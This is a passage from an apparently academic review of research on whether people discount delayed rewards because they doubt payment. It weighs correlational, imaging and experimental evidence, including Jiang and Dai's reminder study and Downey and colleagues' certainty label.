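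Even when researchers keep the questions separate, the correlation may overstate how much people's responses to delay and risk have in common. The discounting formulas assume that $100 is worth twice as much to a person as $50, but most people get less from the second $50 than from the first. Suppose the benefit of money rises with its square root. Someone who values a 50% chance of a benefit at half that benefit would then exchange a 50% chance of $100 for only $25, because the square root of 25 is half the square root of 100. If a year's delay also halves the benefit of a reward to them, they would exchange $100 in a year for $25 today. They appear to discount both risk and delay steeply, partly because extra money benefits them less. People differ in how quickly this benefit declines, and that difference alone can produce a positive correlation.

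#### Comparing the correlation with others

Since the single-process theories do not predict an exact correlation, Johnson and colleagues compared the correlation of 0.25 with those between delay discounting and variables that nobody thinks share a process with it. A meta-analysis by Shamosh and Gray had found that more intelligent people discount delayed rewards less, with a correlation of 0.23. In a study of the Tsimane', an Amerindian people in Bolivia, the correlation between impatience and a father's education was -0.61. Johnson and colleagues argue that two kinds of choice that come from the same process should correlate more strongly than delay discounting does with IQ.

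Measurement error would not reduce a perfect correlation to the observed 0.25. Johnson and colleagues cite a study in which people repeated both kinds of task after three months. The correlation between people's first and second results was between 0.45 and 0.75 for delay and between 0.54 and 0.86 for risk, depending on the method of analysis. Even with the lowest of these figures, a perfect underlying correlation would appear as about 0.49. Correcting the observed 0.25 for unreliability gives between 0.31 and 0.51. This correction may be too large, because most researchers measure both kinds of discounting in a single session, when discounting may be steadier. Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues (2023), in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, also found moderate stability for both delay and risk when people completed the tasks three times.

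Other estimates vary just as much. In their study of smokers, Białaszek and colleagues found a statistically nonsignificant correlation of 0.18 among 90 students. *Impulsive people have a compulsion for immediate gratification*, a 2015 study that is not in the meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.46 for a gain of 200 zlotys and 0.24 for a gain of 5,000, though the latter was not significant.

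*Motivational and myopic mechanisms underlying dopamine medication-induced impulsive-compulsive behaviors in Parkinson's disease* (2023) reports a much higher correlation of 0.60 among 51 patients. With so few patients, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.75. The researchers measured both kinds of discounting with one combined task, which may have raised the correlation if patients answered both kinds of question in similar ways. Patients whose medication had led to impulsive or compulsive behaviour discounted delayed rewards more steeply than other patients, but the two groups did not differ in how they discounted risky rewards.

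### Larger amounts, inflation and culture

If one process makes people discount both delayed and risky rewards, anything that changes one kind of discounting should change the other in the same direction. But as a monetary reward gets larger, people become more willing to wait for it and less willing to gamble on it.

*How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* describes an early demonstration by the economist Richard Thaler that people discount larger delayed sums less. He asked people how much money they would want in a year in place of an immediate sum, and their answers implied discounting of 39% for $60, 34% for $350 and 29% for $4,000.

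Białaszek, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2019), in *On Four Types of Devaluation of Outcomes Due to Their Costs*, tested how the size of a sum affects discounting for delay and for risk in the same people. They gave 160 Polish adults aged 21 to 60 lists of choices about small and large hypothetical sums. The participants discounted small delayed sums more steeply than large ones, by 0.96 standard deviations, but they discounted large risky sums more steeply than small ones, by 0.60 standard deviations. Studies of employees have found the same opposing effects, according to *A systematic review of delay discounting among workers* (2026).

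Not every study finds that the size of a reward clearly affects aversion to risk. Bloomfield asked 18 American students what immediate, certain sum they would value as much as delayed payments and gambles of $10,000 and $1 million. The average k, which measures discounting for delay, was 0.0005 a day for the smaller amount and 0.0002 for the larger one. The difference in h, which measures discounting for risk, was not statistically significant, although ten of the 14 students whose h depended on the amount were more averse to risk with $1 million.

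These results are a serious problem for the theory that people feel risk as delay. In that theory, h is k multiplied by the imagined interval between plays, so making people more patient should also make them more tolerant of risk. The theory can explain why a larger sum makes them less tolerant of risk only if people imagine longer intervals when more money is at stake, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

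One possible defense of the strong form of the implicit-risk hypothesis is that k depends on the expected hazard as well as on h. People may be more cautious about gambling for a large sum but also more confident that someone who has promised it will pay. The Polish experiments on amounts did find such confidence, but too little to outweigh the extra caution. This defense also fits poorly with Bloomfield's results. If h did not fall, her students would have to expect the hazard for $1 million to be at most 40% of the hazard for $10,000, and most people would probably not find a promise of $1 million more believable.

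Johnson and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Ostaszewski, Green and Myerson in which inflation changed people's choices about delayed rewards but not their choices about risky ones. We would expect this from people who understand inflation, because rising prices reduce what money will buy in a year but don't reduce the value of a gamble that pays today. Inflation is a reason to discount delayed rewards even for people who have no doubt they will be paid, so the result is evidence against the strong form but compatible with the weak one.

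Culture also affects the two kinds of discounting differently, according to research by Du, Green and Myerson that Johnson and colleagues also cite. This is less of a problem for the hypothesis, because a difference in trust between two countries would change delay discounting without changing probability discounting. In a country where people often break promises, residents would have good reason to doubt a payment due next year, but no reason to treat a stated 50% chance as anything other than 50%.

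### Factor analysis and brain imaging

Białaszek and Ostaszewski's team also used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measurements that tend to rise and fall together across people. Participants discounted money that they had to wait for, might not win, had to climb stairs for, or had to share with strangers. For each of these four conditions, the researchers found the indifference points for two amounts of money at three levels, such as delays of one month, six months and two years.

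All six indifference points for delay belonged to one factor, and the six for effort belonged to another. The points for risk formed two further factors, separate from delay, and so did the points for sharing. Delay and probability discounting were not significantly correlated for any of the amounts the researchers compared. People who discounted a small sum steeply for one reason also tended to discount a large sum steeply for the same reason, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.59, so the measurements were not simply too crude to detect a relationship.

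When the researchers analysed the areas under the curves instead, they found two factors, one grouping delay with effort and the other grouping risk with sharing. This grouping matches the effect of amount, since people discounted larger sums less steeply for delay and effort but more steeply for risk and sharing. However, the two factors explained only 39% of the variation, and the researchers' preferred method for choosing the number of factors was inconclusive for the areas.

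Brain imaging also suggests that delay and risk involve partly different processes. Weber and Huettel (2008), in *The neural substrates of probabilistic and intertemporal decision making*, scanned people as they chose between real amounts of money that differed either in risk or in delay. Choices about risk produced more activity in the posterior parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex. Choices about delay produced more in the posterior cingulate cortex and the striatum, a region involved in processing rewards. Both kinds of choice activated areas involved in executive control, the ability to direct attention and actions towards a goal.

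The scans also gave weak evidence of general impulsivity, which the correlations do not support. Activity in control regions predicted choosing the more delayed or the less risky reward, while activity in reward regions predicted choosing the riskier one. This suggests that self-control may help people both to wait and to avoid gambles. If so, its effect on differences between people must be small compared with whatever produces the positive correlation.

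Luhmann and colleagues made a closer comparison in the same year by keeping the odds the same in two conditions. Their participants chose between 10 and 20 cents, with chances of winning between 39% and 100%. In one condition people learned at once whether they had won. In the other they had to wait, and the wait was longer for less likely rewards, as it would be under a constant hazard. Waiting produced more activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, one of the areas that Weber and Huettel linked to delay. It also made people less likely to choose the larger, riskier reward. The strong form does not predict this unless the wait made people doubt the odds they had been given.

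The differences in brain activity are harder to interpret than the difference in choices. Even someone who treats a month's wait purely as a risk has to estimate that risk, which they don't have to do when told the chance is 50%, and they may also imagine the month itself. These extra steps could activate other parts of the brain without changing how much the person values the reward. Imaging can therefore show that people think about delay and risk differently, but it cannot easily show whether they value a delayed reward less because they doubt it will arrive.

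### Why the correlation can be weak even if doubt causes discounting

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that people could treat delay as risk and still show a weak correlation, if they differ in how much risk they think a given delay involves. The formula for the strong form shows how large this effect could be. If k is the expected hazard multiplied by h, then

log k = log(expected hazard) + log h

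The first term on the right is a person's belief about the payer, and the second is their attitude to risk. Suppose that the two are independent and that the variance of the beliefs is four times the variance of the attitudes. If the attitudes have a variance of 1, the beliefs have a variance of 4 and log k has a variance of 5. The covariance between log k and log h is 1, because only the attitude is common to both. The correlation is therefore

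1/(√5 × √1) = 0.45

People in this example discount delayed rewards only because they doubt they will be paid. The correlation is low because most of the differences in their discounting come from their beliefs about payment, which do not affect how they value a gamble with stated odds. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of variation in belief.

| Variance of beliefs relative to attitudes | Correlation between delay and probability discounting | Correlation between delay discounting and doubt |
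|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | None, as beliefs do not vary |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

A correlation of 0.25 is therefore compatible with the strong form if the variance of beliefs is 15 times that of attitudes, or about seven times if both kinds of discounting are measured with a reliability of 0.7. Johnson and colleagues' comparison with IQ is much less persuasive as a result, because a shared cause does not guarantee a minimum correlation. The separate factors for delay and risk are not decisive either, because a person's belief about the payer affects all of their choices about delay and none of their choices about stated odds, so it would by itself create a factor for delay.

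This defence of the hypothesis can be tested. If beliefs and attitudes are independent, the correlation should equal the standard deviation of log h divided by that of log k. In the study of Parkinson's patients, these were about 0.45 and 0.69, so the predicted correlation was 0.65, and the observed correlation was 0.60. The strong form roughly fits that sample, but so would any theory in which k is h multiplied by something unrelated to h. The average correlation of 0.25 is too low for the strong form if most samples resemble this one, but about right if delay discounting usually varies much more than probability discounting, as it did in Takahashi's sample, where the correlation was 0.20. Nobody seems to have made this comparison across all the studies in the meta-analysis.

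Green and Myerson report that people who steeply discount delayed money do not necessarily discount delayed health outcomes steeply. Differences in belief might also help explain this. A general dislike of waiting should make the two correlate, but beliefs can be more specific, since someone may trust a bank and doubt a doctor. However, people may also be more impatient for some things than for others.

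Johnson and colleagues suggest that people could also differ in how long a delay feels to them. They also note that people may compare the two amounts and the two delays directly, without calculating a discounted value. If so, discount rates are imperfect measures of how people respond to delay and risk, and the correlation between the two rates is weaker evidence about either theory.

#### Matching a delay with a risk

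*Impulsive people have a compulsion for immediate gratification* reports a measure that comes closer to how likely people think a delayed reward is to arrive. Participants matched a certain but delayed sum with an immediate chance of receiving the same sum. If someone finds 5,000 zlotys in a year as good as an 80% chance of 5,000 zlotys today, the year's wait bothers them as much as a 20% risk of getting nothing. If the strong form of the hypothesis is right, this matching chance is how likely they think they are to receive the delayed sum.

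For gains, the matching chances correlated with delay discounting at 0.58 for 200 zlotys and 0.69 for 5,000 zlotys. Their correlations with probability discounting were only 0.08 and 0.15, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that impulsive people want a reward immediately whether or not it is certain.

The strong form predicts the same pattern, because the matching chance depends only on a person's belief about the payer. Pure time preference makes the slightly different prediction that people who discount risky rewards steeply will have higher matching chances, because they should demand a higher chance of immediate money before giving up delayed money they are sure will come. The study found no such relationship, which slightly favours the implicit-risk hypothesis. The evidence is weak because the three tasks were similar, and a tendency to answer similar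 questions in similar ways could have hidden the relationship.

#### What doubt would have to explain

The strong form can hold despite a weak correlation between delay discounting and attitude to risk only if doubt explains nearly all the remaining differences in delay discounting. The last column of the table shows how strongly doubt would have to correlate with delay discounting. In the study of smokers by Białaszek and colleagues, the correlation between doubt and attitude to risk was only 0.05, so it is reasonable to assume they are independent. But delay discounting had a correlation of only 0.38 with doubt and 0.18 with attitude to risk, and the two together explained about 17% of its variation.

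If the strong form were true and there were no measurement error, they would explain all of it. If all three measures had a reliability of 0.7, they should still explain about half. This comparison does not rule out the strong form, because people's stated probabilities may be a poor guide to the doubts they act on. But it is better evidence against the strong form than the weak correlation between delay and probability discounting is. The weak form is consistent with both results, because under it people can differ in impatience as well as in trust.

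## Experiments that change how certain a delayed reward seems

If people discount delayed rewards because they doubt they will be paid, a new reason for doubt should make them discount more steeply, and reassurance should make them discount less. Such experiments avoid the main weakness of correlational studies because they randomly assign who gets the new reason for doubt. Very few researchers have run them. Jiang and Dai lowered students' confidence in a payment and found much steeper discounting, whereas Downey and colleagues raised people's confidence and found no clear change.

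Bixter and Luhmann found earlier, in *Evidence for Implicit Risk*, that people accept a delayed and risky reward more often if they learn about the delay before the odds. They also describe a model of the decision process that fits this pattern.

A simplified example of our own shows how the order of the information could matter. Suppose people guess that a payment due in 12 days has a 90% chance of arriving. Someone who learns of the wait first and then reads that the chance is 85% may replace their guess with that figure, and value $44 at 0.85 × 44 = $37.40. Someone who reads 85% first may lower it when they learn of the wait, and value the money at 0.85 × 0.9 × 44 = $33.66.

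Jiang and Dai object that Bixter and Luhmann never changed how much risk people perceived. The offers also stated a risk explicitly, which ordinary discounting tasks don't do. The result shows that people connect delay with risk once an experimenter mentions risk, but they may not otherwise.

### Asking students to send a reminder

Jiang and Dai first checked whether students base their ratings of certainty on their earlier choices. Students made choices involving 40 yuan (about $6), and each received the outcome of one randomly chosen decision. They also moved a slider to show how likely they thought they were to receive the delayed money. Some did this before choosing and others after.

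The order of the tasks had little effect on the certainty ratings. Among the 80 students in the analysis, the average area for certainty was 0.47 when the choices came first and 0.49 when the ratings came first, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. There was also no sign that asking about certainty made students doubt the rewards. Students who rated their chances first discounted slightly less than the others, though the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Individual students could still have adjusted one set of answers to match the other.

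In the second experiment, half of the students received the same payment instructions as before. The others were told that they would have to remind the experimenter on the day any delayed payment was due. Jiang and Dai analysed data from 59 students. Those who had to send a reminder thought payment less likely, with an area for certainty of 0.339 against 0.563. They also discounted more steeply, with an area of 0.370 against 0.658. The difference in discounting was about one standard deviation, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6.

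This is the best evidence so far that a reason to doubt a delayed reward will arrive can make people discount it more. Jiang and Dai then estimated how much of delay's effect on value operates through perceived risk. Their path coefficients show how many standard deviations value falls when delay increases by one standard deviation.

| Group | Effect through perceived risk | Remaining effect of delay | Share through perceived risk |
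|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | -0.080 | -0.604 | 12% |
| Reminder required | -0.291 | -0.406 | 42% |

We calculated the shares in the last column ourselves by dividing the effect through risk by the total effect. Under the instructions most researchers use, perceived risk accounted for about an eighth of delay's effect, though given the margin of error, the share could be from about 1% to 23%. The share was much larger when students had an obvious reason to worry, but even then more than half of the effect did not depend on their ratings. Jiang and Dai take this as evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis.

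The percentages are less reliable than the comparison between the two groups because Jiang and Dai randomly assigned the reminder but not how much doubt each student felt at each delay. The true percentages are higher if the slider measured doubt poorly, and lower if impatient students tended to give low ratings for some other reason.

#### The cost of remembering

A reminder is also a nuisance, because the student has to keep track of the date, perhaps for a year, and then send a message for $6. Someone who is sure they will remember could still accept less money today to avoid the bother.

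The results are compatible with such a nuisance. The reminder lowered the area for discounting by 0.288 and the area for certainty by 0.224. If value falls one for one with certainty, that leaves 0.064 of the fall in the discounting area unexplained. A nuisance equivalent to losing about 2.50 yuan would account for this, since it would lower every indifference point by roughly 0.06 of the 40 yuan. To explain the whole difference in discounting, the nuisance would have to be equivalent to losing about 11.50 yuan, more than a quarter of the payment. That seems high for one message, though perhaps not for a year of keeping it in mind. The path coefficients for each group cannot reveal a nuisance of this kind, because it is the same at every delay.

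The doubt that the reminder created may also have been more about students' own memory than about the experimenter's honesty. The implicit-risk hypothesis covers both kinds of doubt, but participants in an ordinary discounting study have no such reason to worry about forgetting.

#### An unusually patient comparison group

The areas from all three of Jiang and Dai's experiments give some reason for caution about the size of the effect. In the third experiment, every student had to send a reminder.

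| Group | Reminder required? | Area for certainty | Area for delay discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, choices first | No | 0.473 | 0.402 |
| Experiment 2, standard instructions | No | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Experiment 2, reminder | Yes | 0.339 | 0.370 |
| Experiment 3, waits given in days | Yes | 0.469 | 0.452 |
| Experiment 3, waits given as dates | Yes | 0.573 | 0.565 |

Students given standard instructions were far more patient in the second experiment than in the first. The difference, 0.256, is almost as large as the effect of the reminder. Small differences in the delays would change the areas by only about 0.01. Students in the third experiment who had to send a reminder and saw the waits in days were about as confident as students in the first experiment who did not have to send one.

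These comparisons suggest that some of the large difference in the second experiment may have come from an unusually patient comparison group. They are between different batches of students, so they don't invalidate that experiment's randomized comparison, but another laboratory should repeat the experiment with more people.

Jiang and Dai's method of screening answers is a smaller concern. They dropped anyone whose valuation of the money fell by less than a tenth of the full amount between the shortest and longest delays. A student who trusted the experimenter completely and didn't mind waiting a year would be dropped. In the second experiment, screening removed 15 of the 74 students, seven from one group and eight from the other, so it probably did not create the difference between the groups. But it may have removed some of the people with the least doubt.

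### Making the same wait feel shorter

People discount less when they see a date, such as April 3, than when they see the same wait as a number of days. Jiang and Dai used this date/delay effect to change how long a wait felt. In their third experiment, 54 students saw dates and 54 saw numbers of days. Those who saw dates rated the waits as shorter, thought payment was more likely, and discounted less.

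The evidence that the wording changed ratings of length was very strong, but the evidence that it changed certainty and discounting was much weaker. For these two outcomes, the data were only about three times as likely if the wording mattered as if it did not, which is around the minimum that researchers usually accept. Jiang and Dai also estimated that about two thirds of delay's effect on perceived risk came through how long the wait felt.

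They conclude that when a wait feels longer, it seems riskier, and that the added risk increases discounting. But Takahashi and colleagues suggested that perceived length affects doubt and discounting separately. If so, the wording would change both even if doubt had no effect on discounting. The third experiment is therefore better evidence that perceived length affects doubt than that doubt affects discounting.

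Jiang and Dai's measure of perceived length also has a problem. Students placed each wait between "very short" and "very long", and people may interpret these labels differently when they are thinking about dates. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, showed that such scales can mislead. People who rated "3 h and 50 min" gave higher ratings of length than a separate group who rated "2 and a half days".

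Bröder and Krauß replaced the scale with a task that has right answers. Participants saw a date and a number of days and had six seconds to decide which was nearer, or which was further away. A wait given as a date seemed about 17% shorter than the same wait in days in the first study, of 140 people, and about 7% shorter in the second, of 80 people. Bröder and Krauß trust the second figure more, because that study included easier comparisons and checked that people were not just picking the date whichever question they were asked.

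They leave open whether this is enough to explain the effect on discounting, but a rough calculation suggests that it isn't. Jiang and Dai's students who saw days had an area of 0.452, which implies a k of about 0.0086 per day if they discount hyperbolically. Making every wait feel 7% shorter has the same effect as reducing k by 7%, and would raise the area to about 0.47. The students who saw dates had an area of 0.565, and dates would have to make waits feel about 40% shorter to produce that.

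*From Distance to Ambiguity Perception* (2026) offers a possible reason for the shortfall. Across five experiments, the date wording affected choices at delays of both 15 and 450 days. At 15 days, the wording worked by changing how distant the reward seemed, but at 450 days it no longer changed perceived distance and instead worked by changing how ambiguous the time seemed. Jiang and Dai's areas under the curve depend heavily on long waits, since delays from 180 to 365 days make up half of the curve's width. Their dates may have worked partly by changing how vague the future seemed, which they did not measure.

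### Labelling the money as certain

Downey and colleagues tried to remove doubt instead of adding it. They randomly assigned American adults to two versions of a discounting task with hypothetical money. One version put the words "100% chance of" before both the $500 available now and the $1,000 available later. The other gave only the amounts. Of the 370 people who finished, they analysed the 283 who passed checks on attention and data quality.

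The label raised people's stated certainty by 9.7 points out of 100, from an average of roughly 64 across all delays to roughly 74. People who had just read "100% chance" were still far from fully convinced. They had some reason for doubt, since the instructions also told them that the money was not real.

Discounting did not change significantly (p = 0.115), and the groups differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Certainty remained correlated with discounting in both groups. Downey and colleagues conclude that the label has little or no effect on measured discounting.

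The confidence interval is too wide to support much more than that. Discount rates of two participants one standard deviation apart differed by a factor of about 50, so even a standardized difference of 0.19 means that the delay at which $1,000 lost half its value roughly doubled, from about 44 days without the label to 92 days with it. The interval runs from a 16% shorter delay with the label to one about five times as long. If the true effect were 0.19, a study of this size would have had about a one-in-six chance of detecting it at the strict threshold that Downey and colleagues used.

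The study's correlation of 0.28 between average certainty and discounting also predicts a change too small to detect. If doubt causing discounting explained all of that correlation, an extra 9.7 points of certainty should lengthen the half-value delay by about 60%. The observed increase was about 110%. The result therefore shows only that the label did not have a very large effect, not that doubt has no effect on discounting.

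#### When both rewards become more certain

Downey and colleagues consider several reasons for the lack of a clear effect. One is that the label applied to both the immediate and the delayed reward. Participants' certainty rose about equally at every delay, including when they rated their chance of getting $1,000 immediately.

Suppose someone thinks $500 now has an 80% chance of arriving and $1,000 in a year has a 40% chance. If they value each reward at its expected payout, both are worth $400, so they are indifferent. The table shows what happens if the label makes them more confident.

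| Change in certainty | Value of $500 now | Value of $1,000 in a year | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 × 500 = $400 | 0.40 × 1,000 = $400 | Indifferent |
| Both chances rise by a quarter | 1.00 × 500 = $500 | 0.50 × 1,000 = $500 | Indifferent |
| Only the later chance rises by a quarter | 0.80 × 500 = $400 | 0.50 × 1,000 = $500 | Wait |
| Both chances rise by ten points | 0.90 × 500 = $450 | 0.50 × 1,000 = $500 | Wait |

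Only the ratio between the two chances matters. If the label raises both in the same proportion, the choice stays the same.

The last row is a problem for this explanation, because Downey and colleagues found that certainty rose by a similar number of points, not in the same proportion. Adding ten points increases a small chance proportionally more than a large one, so the label should have made people somewhat more willing to wait. But the effect is tiny when the two chances are close. If they rise from 80% and 76% to 90% and 86%, their ratio only goes from 0.950 to 0.956. Participants were typically indifferent at a delay of about two months, when the two chances were probably close.

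Downey and colleagues did not ask people how certain they were of getting the $500. They assume the rating would be similar to the one for an immediate $1,000, and cite an earlier study in which the amount did not affect how certain people were when the money was available at once.

They also suggest that the label may have an effect too small for their study to detect, or may not change certainty enough. Finally, past experience may cause both doubt and discounting, in which case removing the doubt would not reduce the discounting. People with higher incomes tended to be more certain, which would fit this explanation, but the relationship did not meet the study's threshold for significance.

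#### Did the label slow the loss of confidence?

For the label to change choices, it should make certainty fall more slowly with delay. The study's two analyses seem to conflict on whether it did. In a straight-line analysis, certainty fell by 0.14 points per month, with no sign of a difference between the groups (p = 0.92). But when Downey and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to each person's ratings, the typical rate of decline was about five times slower with the label (p = 0.001). On these curves, the chance of payment falls to half after about 7 years without the label and 35 years with it.

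Neither analysis is ideal. The delays ran from zero to 26 years, so the slope of a straight line depends mostly on the ratings for 8 and 26 years and barely reflects those for the first few months. The hyperbola has to start at 100% for an immediate reward, although many participants rated it lower. If the label only raised every rating by ten points, the fitted hyperbola would wrongly show a slower decline.

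People who answered 100 for every delay may also have greatly affected the result. Their ratings never declined, so the researchers subtracted 0.01 from the last rating to fit a rate, which makes that rate extremely small. If the share of people answering this way was about 15 percentage points higher with the label, that alone could produce the whole difference between the groups. The label may have fully convinced a minority without changing how quickly anyone else's confidence fell.

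### Insurance in a survival game

In a more recent experiment, reducing uncertainty did change some people's choices. In *Uncertainty amplifies the impact of scarcity on delay of gratification* (Arroyave, Molina and colleagues, 2026), 230 people in Colombia played an online game about managing a household budget. Players had to keep both their money and their well-being above zero despite unpredictable costs and random events such as illness. They earned more real money the longer they survived.

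Players started with either $90 or $300 in game money. On day 6, some received a $100 bonus, some received insurance against expensive decisions and bad events until day 16, and the rest received nothing. They then chose between a sum they could use immediately and four times as much on day 16.

| Starting budget and aid | Chose to wait | Waiting players who survived to day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| $90, no aid | 10% | 0% |
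| $90, insurance | 45% | 53% |
| $300, no aid | 67% | 77% |
| $300, insurance | 70% | 78% |

Insurance made poor players much more willing to wait and had almost no effect on rich ones. Arroyave and colleagues interpret this to mean that uncertainty amplifies the effects of scarcity. The players' chances of survival may explain the result more simply. A reward four times as large is worth waiting for, on average, if the chance of collecting it is above 25%. Insurance raised poor players' chance from well below 25% to well above it. Rich players' chance was already above 25%, and insurance hardly changed it.

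We would expect this if people respond to the risk of losing a delayed reward. However, insurance also reduced the players' need for cash. A player who knows that no large bills are coming can wait, even if they never doubted the later payment. Arroyave and colleagues emphasize this explanation, describing insurance as freeing money that players would otherwise keep in reserve. They did not ask players how likely they thought they were to collect the reward, so the experiment cannot separate doubt from need. Taking the money early could also affect survival, which makes this game quite different from an ordinary choice between two payments.

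### When payment is certain but its value is not

People offered a "100% chance of $1,000" in a year may still be unsure what the money will be worth to them then. The volatility model in *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* deals with this uncertainty. The researchers tested the model in three experiments with a total of 158 people.

In the model, a reward's size varies like the amount of food that a £10 voucher will buy. Increases and decreases are equally likely, so the expected size stays the same, but the range of possible sizes widens. If the volatility, σ², is the variance that each unit of time adds, a delay of D adds σ²D. The researchers also assume that even an immediate reward has some uncertainty, θ², and that people value rewards in proportion to their expected size divided by their variance. The value of a delayed reward relative to an immediate one is then

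V/A = θ²/(θ² + σ²D)

Writing m for 1/θ² gives

V = A/(1 + mσ²D)

This is the usual hyperbolic formula with k = mσ². The parameter m measures how strongly a person dislikes variation, so people discount steeply when the reward is variable and they are averse to risk.

The hyperbola depends on the assumption that people divide by the variance. If they instead subtracted an amount proportional to the variance, value would fall in a straight line. The researchers compared the two rules using choices between immediate gambles, and dividing by the variance fitted the choices better for 39 of 45 people.

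#### Three experiments with changing prices

In the first experiment, 20 people imagined running a farm. They watched the prices of wheat, chicken and beans change over simulated weeks, then named the lowest guaranteed price they would accept now instead of selling at the market price later. They discounted future sales more steeply for products whose prices varied more. But the delays were only simulated, and participants received any bonus the same day.

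The second experiment used real delays of up to 17 weeks. Participants chose when to sell two products that both started at £25. One had a constant underlying price, and the other's price typically moved up or down by £3.50 a week. Among the 45 people in the analysis, the discount rate was about 45% higher for the changeable product. The increase was greatest for people who were risk-averse and thought the changeable price was much less predictable.

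In separate choices between gambles, the typical participant had an m of about 0.0006. With a weekly variance of 3.5² = 12.25, the model gives a k of about 0.007 per week, so volatility alone would reduce the value of a £25 sale in 17 weeks to about £22.30, a modest effect for prices that change this much.

The third experiment repeated the farm task online, with 93 people in the analysis, and discounting again rose with volatility. However, participants did not say that the most changeable price would become unpredictable any faster than the constant one. In the model, volatility affects choices through beliefs about how quickly prices become unpredictable. The researchers suspect that people paid less attention online, but if so, it is unclear why their choices still followed the volatility of the prices.

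The experiments added a risk to the delayed reward, and people may simply have disliked that risk, which wouldn't explain why they discount a fixed sum of money. The researchers answer that people who reacted more strongly to volatility also discounted ordinary delayed money more steeply, with correlations of 0.49 in the first experiment and 0.22 in the third. In the second experiment, people's discounting of the constant product was related to their dislike of risk and to how uncertain they thought its future price was. These findings support a connection, but the correlations are modest, and the one from the first experiment comes from only 17 people. The correlations could also arise because people for whom extra money brings rapidly diminishing benefits tend to discount both risky and delayed money steeply.

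The model makes a different prediction about Downey and colleagues' label. Suppose θ² is 1, a delay adds a variance of 1, and both rewards share a further uncertainty of 1 because people don't quite believe the survey. The delayed reward is then worth (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 1) = 67% of the immediate one. If a label removes the shared uncertainty, the figure drops to 1/(1 + 1) = 50%. Reassuring people about both rewards would make them discount more, because delay would account for a larger share of the remaining uncertainty. The label's observed effect was in the opposite direction, though it was not significant.

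### Why the reminder and the label gave different results

The reminder changed certainty by about 0.8 standard deviations and the label by about 0.4, which accounts for some of the difference in their effects on discounting. But if discounting had responded to certainty in the same proportion in both experiments, the label should have changed discounting by about 0.5 standard deviations. That is above the upper end of Downey and colleagues' confidence interval, about 0.4. Either the reminder also worked in other ways, such as through the effort it required, or Jiang and Dai's small sample exaggerated its effect. The reminder also applied only to the delayed payment, while the label applied to both payments.

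It may matter even more that one experiment added doubt and the other removed it. Adding doubt can always make a payment less attractive, but reassurance can only restore the value that doubt had taken away. On the curve fitted to Downey and colleagues' unlabelled group, a payment two months away has about a 98% chance of arriving, yet the typical participant valued it at only half its amount. Removing the last 2% of doubt could not have made much difference. This agrees with Jiang and Dai's finding that perceived risk accounted for only about 12% of delay's effect under standard instructions. Both experiments are consistent with doubt being a real cause of discounting, but usually a small one when people have no particular reason to distrust the payer.

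The experiments differed in other ways too. Jiang and Dai's students could win real money from an experimenter they had met, whereas Downey and colleagues' participants answered questions online about money they would never receive. People may be confused when told that an imaginary payment is certain, and some in the general population may have learned from experience not to believe such assurances.

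#### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would use real payments, change only the certainty of the delayed reward, and separate doubt from effort. Researchers could randomly assign people to four conditions, and the predicted results would depend on what caused the reminder's effect.

| Condition for the delayed payment | If doubt increases discounting | If only effort matters |
|---|---|---|
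| Standard instructions | Baseline | Baseline |
| Participant must send a reminder or lose the money | Steeper | Steeper |
| Participant must send a reminder, but the experimenter phones if they forget | Close to baseline | Steeper |
| Participant receives a voucher today that becomes valid on the later date | Shallower | Baseline |

The phone call still requires most of the effort but removes the risk of forgetting. The voucher removes most doubt about whether the payer will deliver and requires nothing from the participant. The immediate reward should also be a voucher, so that the two rewards differ only in date. If past experience causes both doubt and discounting, the voucher should make people more certain that the reward will arrive without changing their choices.

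The researchers should ask only half of the participants how certain they are of receiving each reward, to see whether the question itself affects choices. They would need many more people than either existing experiment had. Each condition would need about 435 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the label's 0.19 at the conventional significance threshold.

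## Experiments that attach stated odds to delayed rewards

An immediate payment is both sooner and more certain than a delayed one. Experimenters can remove that certainty by turning both payments into gambles. If people choose $100 now over $110 in four weeks because only the $100 is certain, fewer should choose it when each payment has a 50% chance of arriving. If they choose it only because they dislike waiting, these odds should not change their choice.

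### Making the immediate payment risky

In 1995 Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma gave six groups a hypothetical choice between 100 Dutch guilders and 110 guilders four weeks later. The 100 guilders would arrive immediately for three groups and after 26 weeks for the other three. Both amounts had the same chance of being paid, which was 100%, 90% or 50% depending on the group.

| Chance of payment | Chose 100 now over 110 in 4 weeks | Chose 100 in 26 weeks over 110 in 30 weeks |
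|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 54% | 25% |
| 50% | 39% | 33% |

When payment was certain, most people took the immediate money, but most were willing to wait when both payments were far off. The share choosing the earlier payment was 45 percentage points lower when both were far off. When the chance of payment was 50%, it was only 6 points lower.

Neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting alone can explain this. Someone who values 110 guilders in four weeks at 95 guilders today should prefer a 50% chance of 100 guilders now to a 50% chance of 110 later, for the same reason that they prefer the certain 100. The magnitude effect doesn't explain it either, because a 50% chance makes the stakes smaller, and people are usually less patient when the stakes are small.

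Keren and Roelofsma also found the reverse effect. People often prefer a smaller, certain payment to a larger, risky one, but this preference weakened when both payments were delayed. People seemed to treat the certain payment as less certain when it was delayed.

Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman partly replicated the first result in 2005. In one of their experiments, 124 people made hypothetical choices that showed how much certain, immediate money they would accept instead of each payment. *Risk in Time*, by Epper and Fehr-Duda, lists the average values.

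| Payment | Value if certain | Value with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $100 now | $100.00 | $38.32 |
| $110 in 4 months | $70.52 | $35.46 |
| $100 in 26 months | $41.11 | $23.34 |
| $110 in 30 months | $47.85 | $23.75 |

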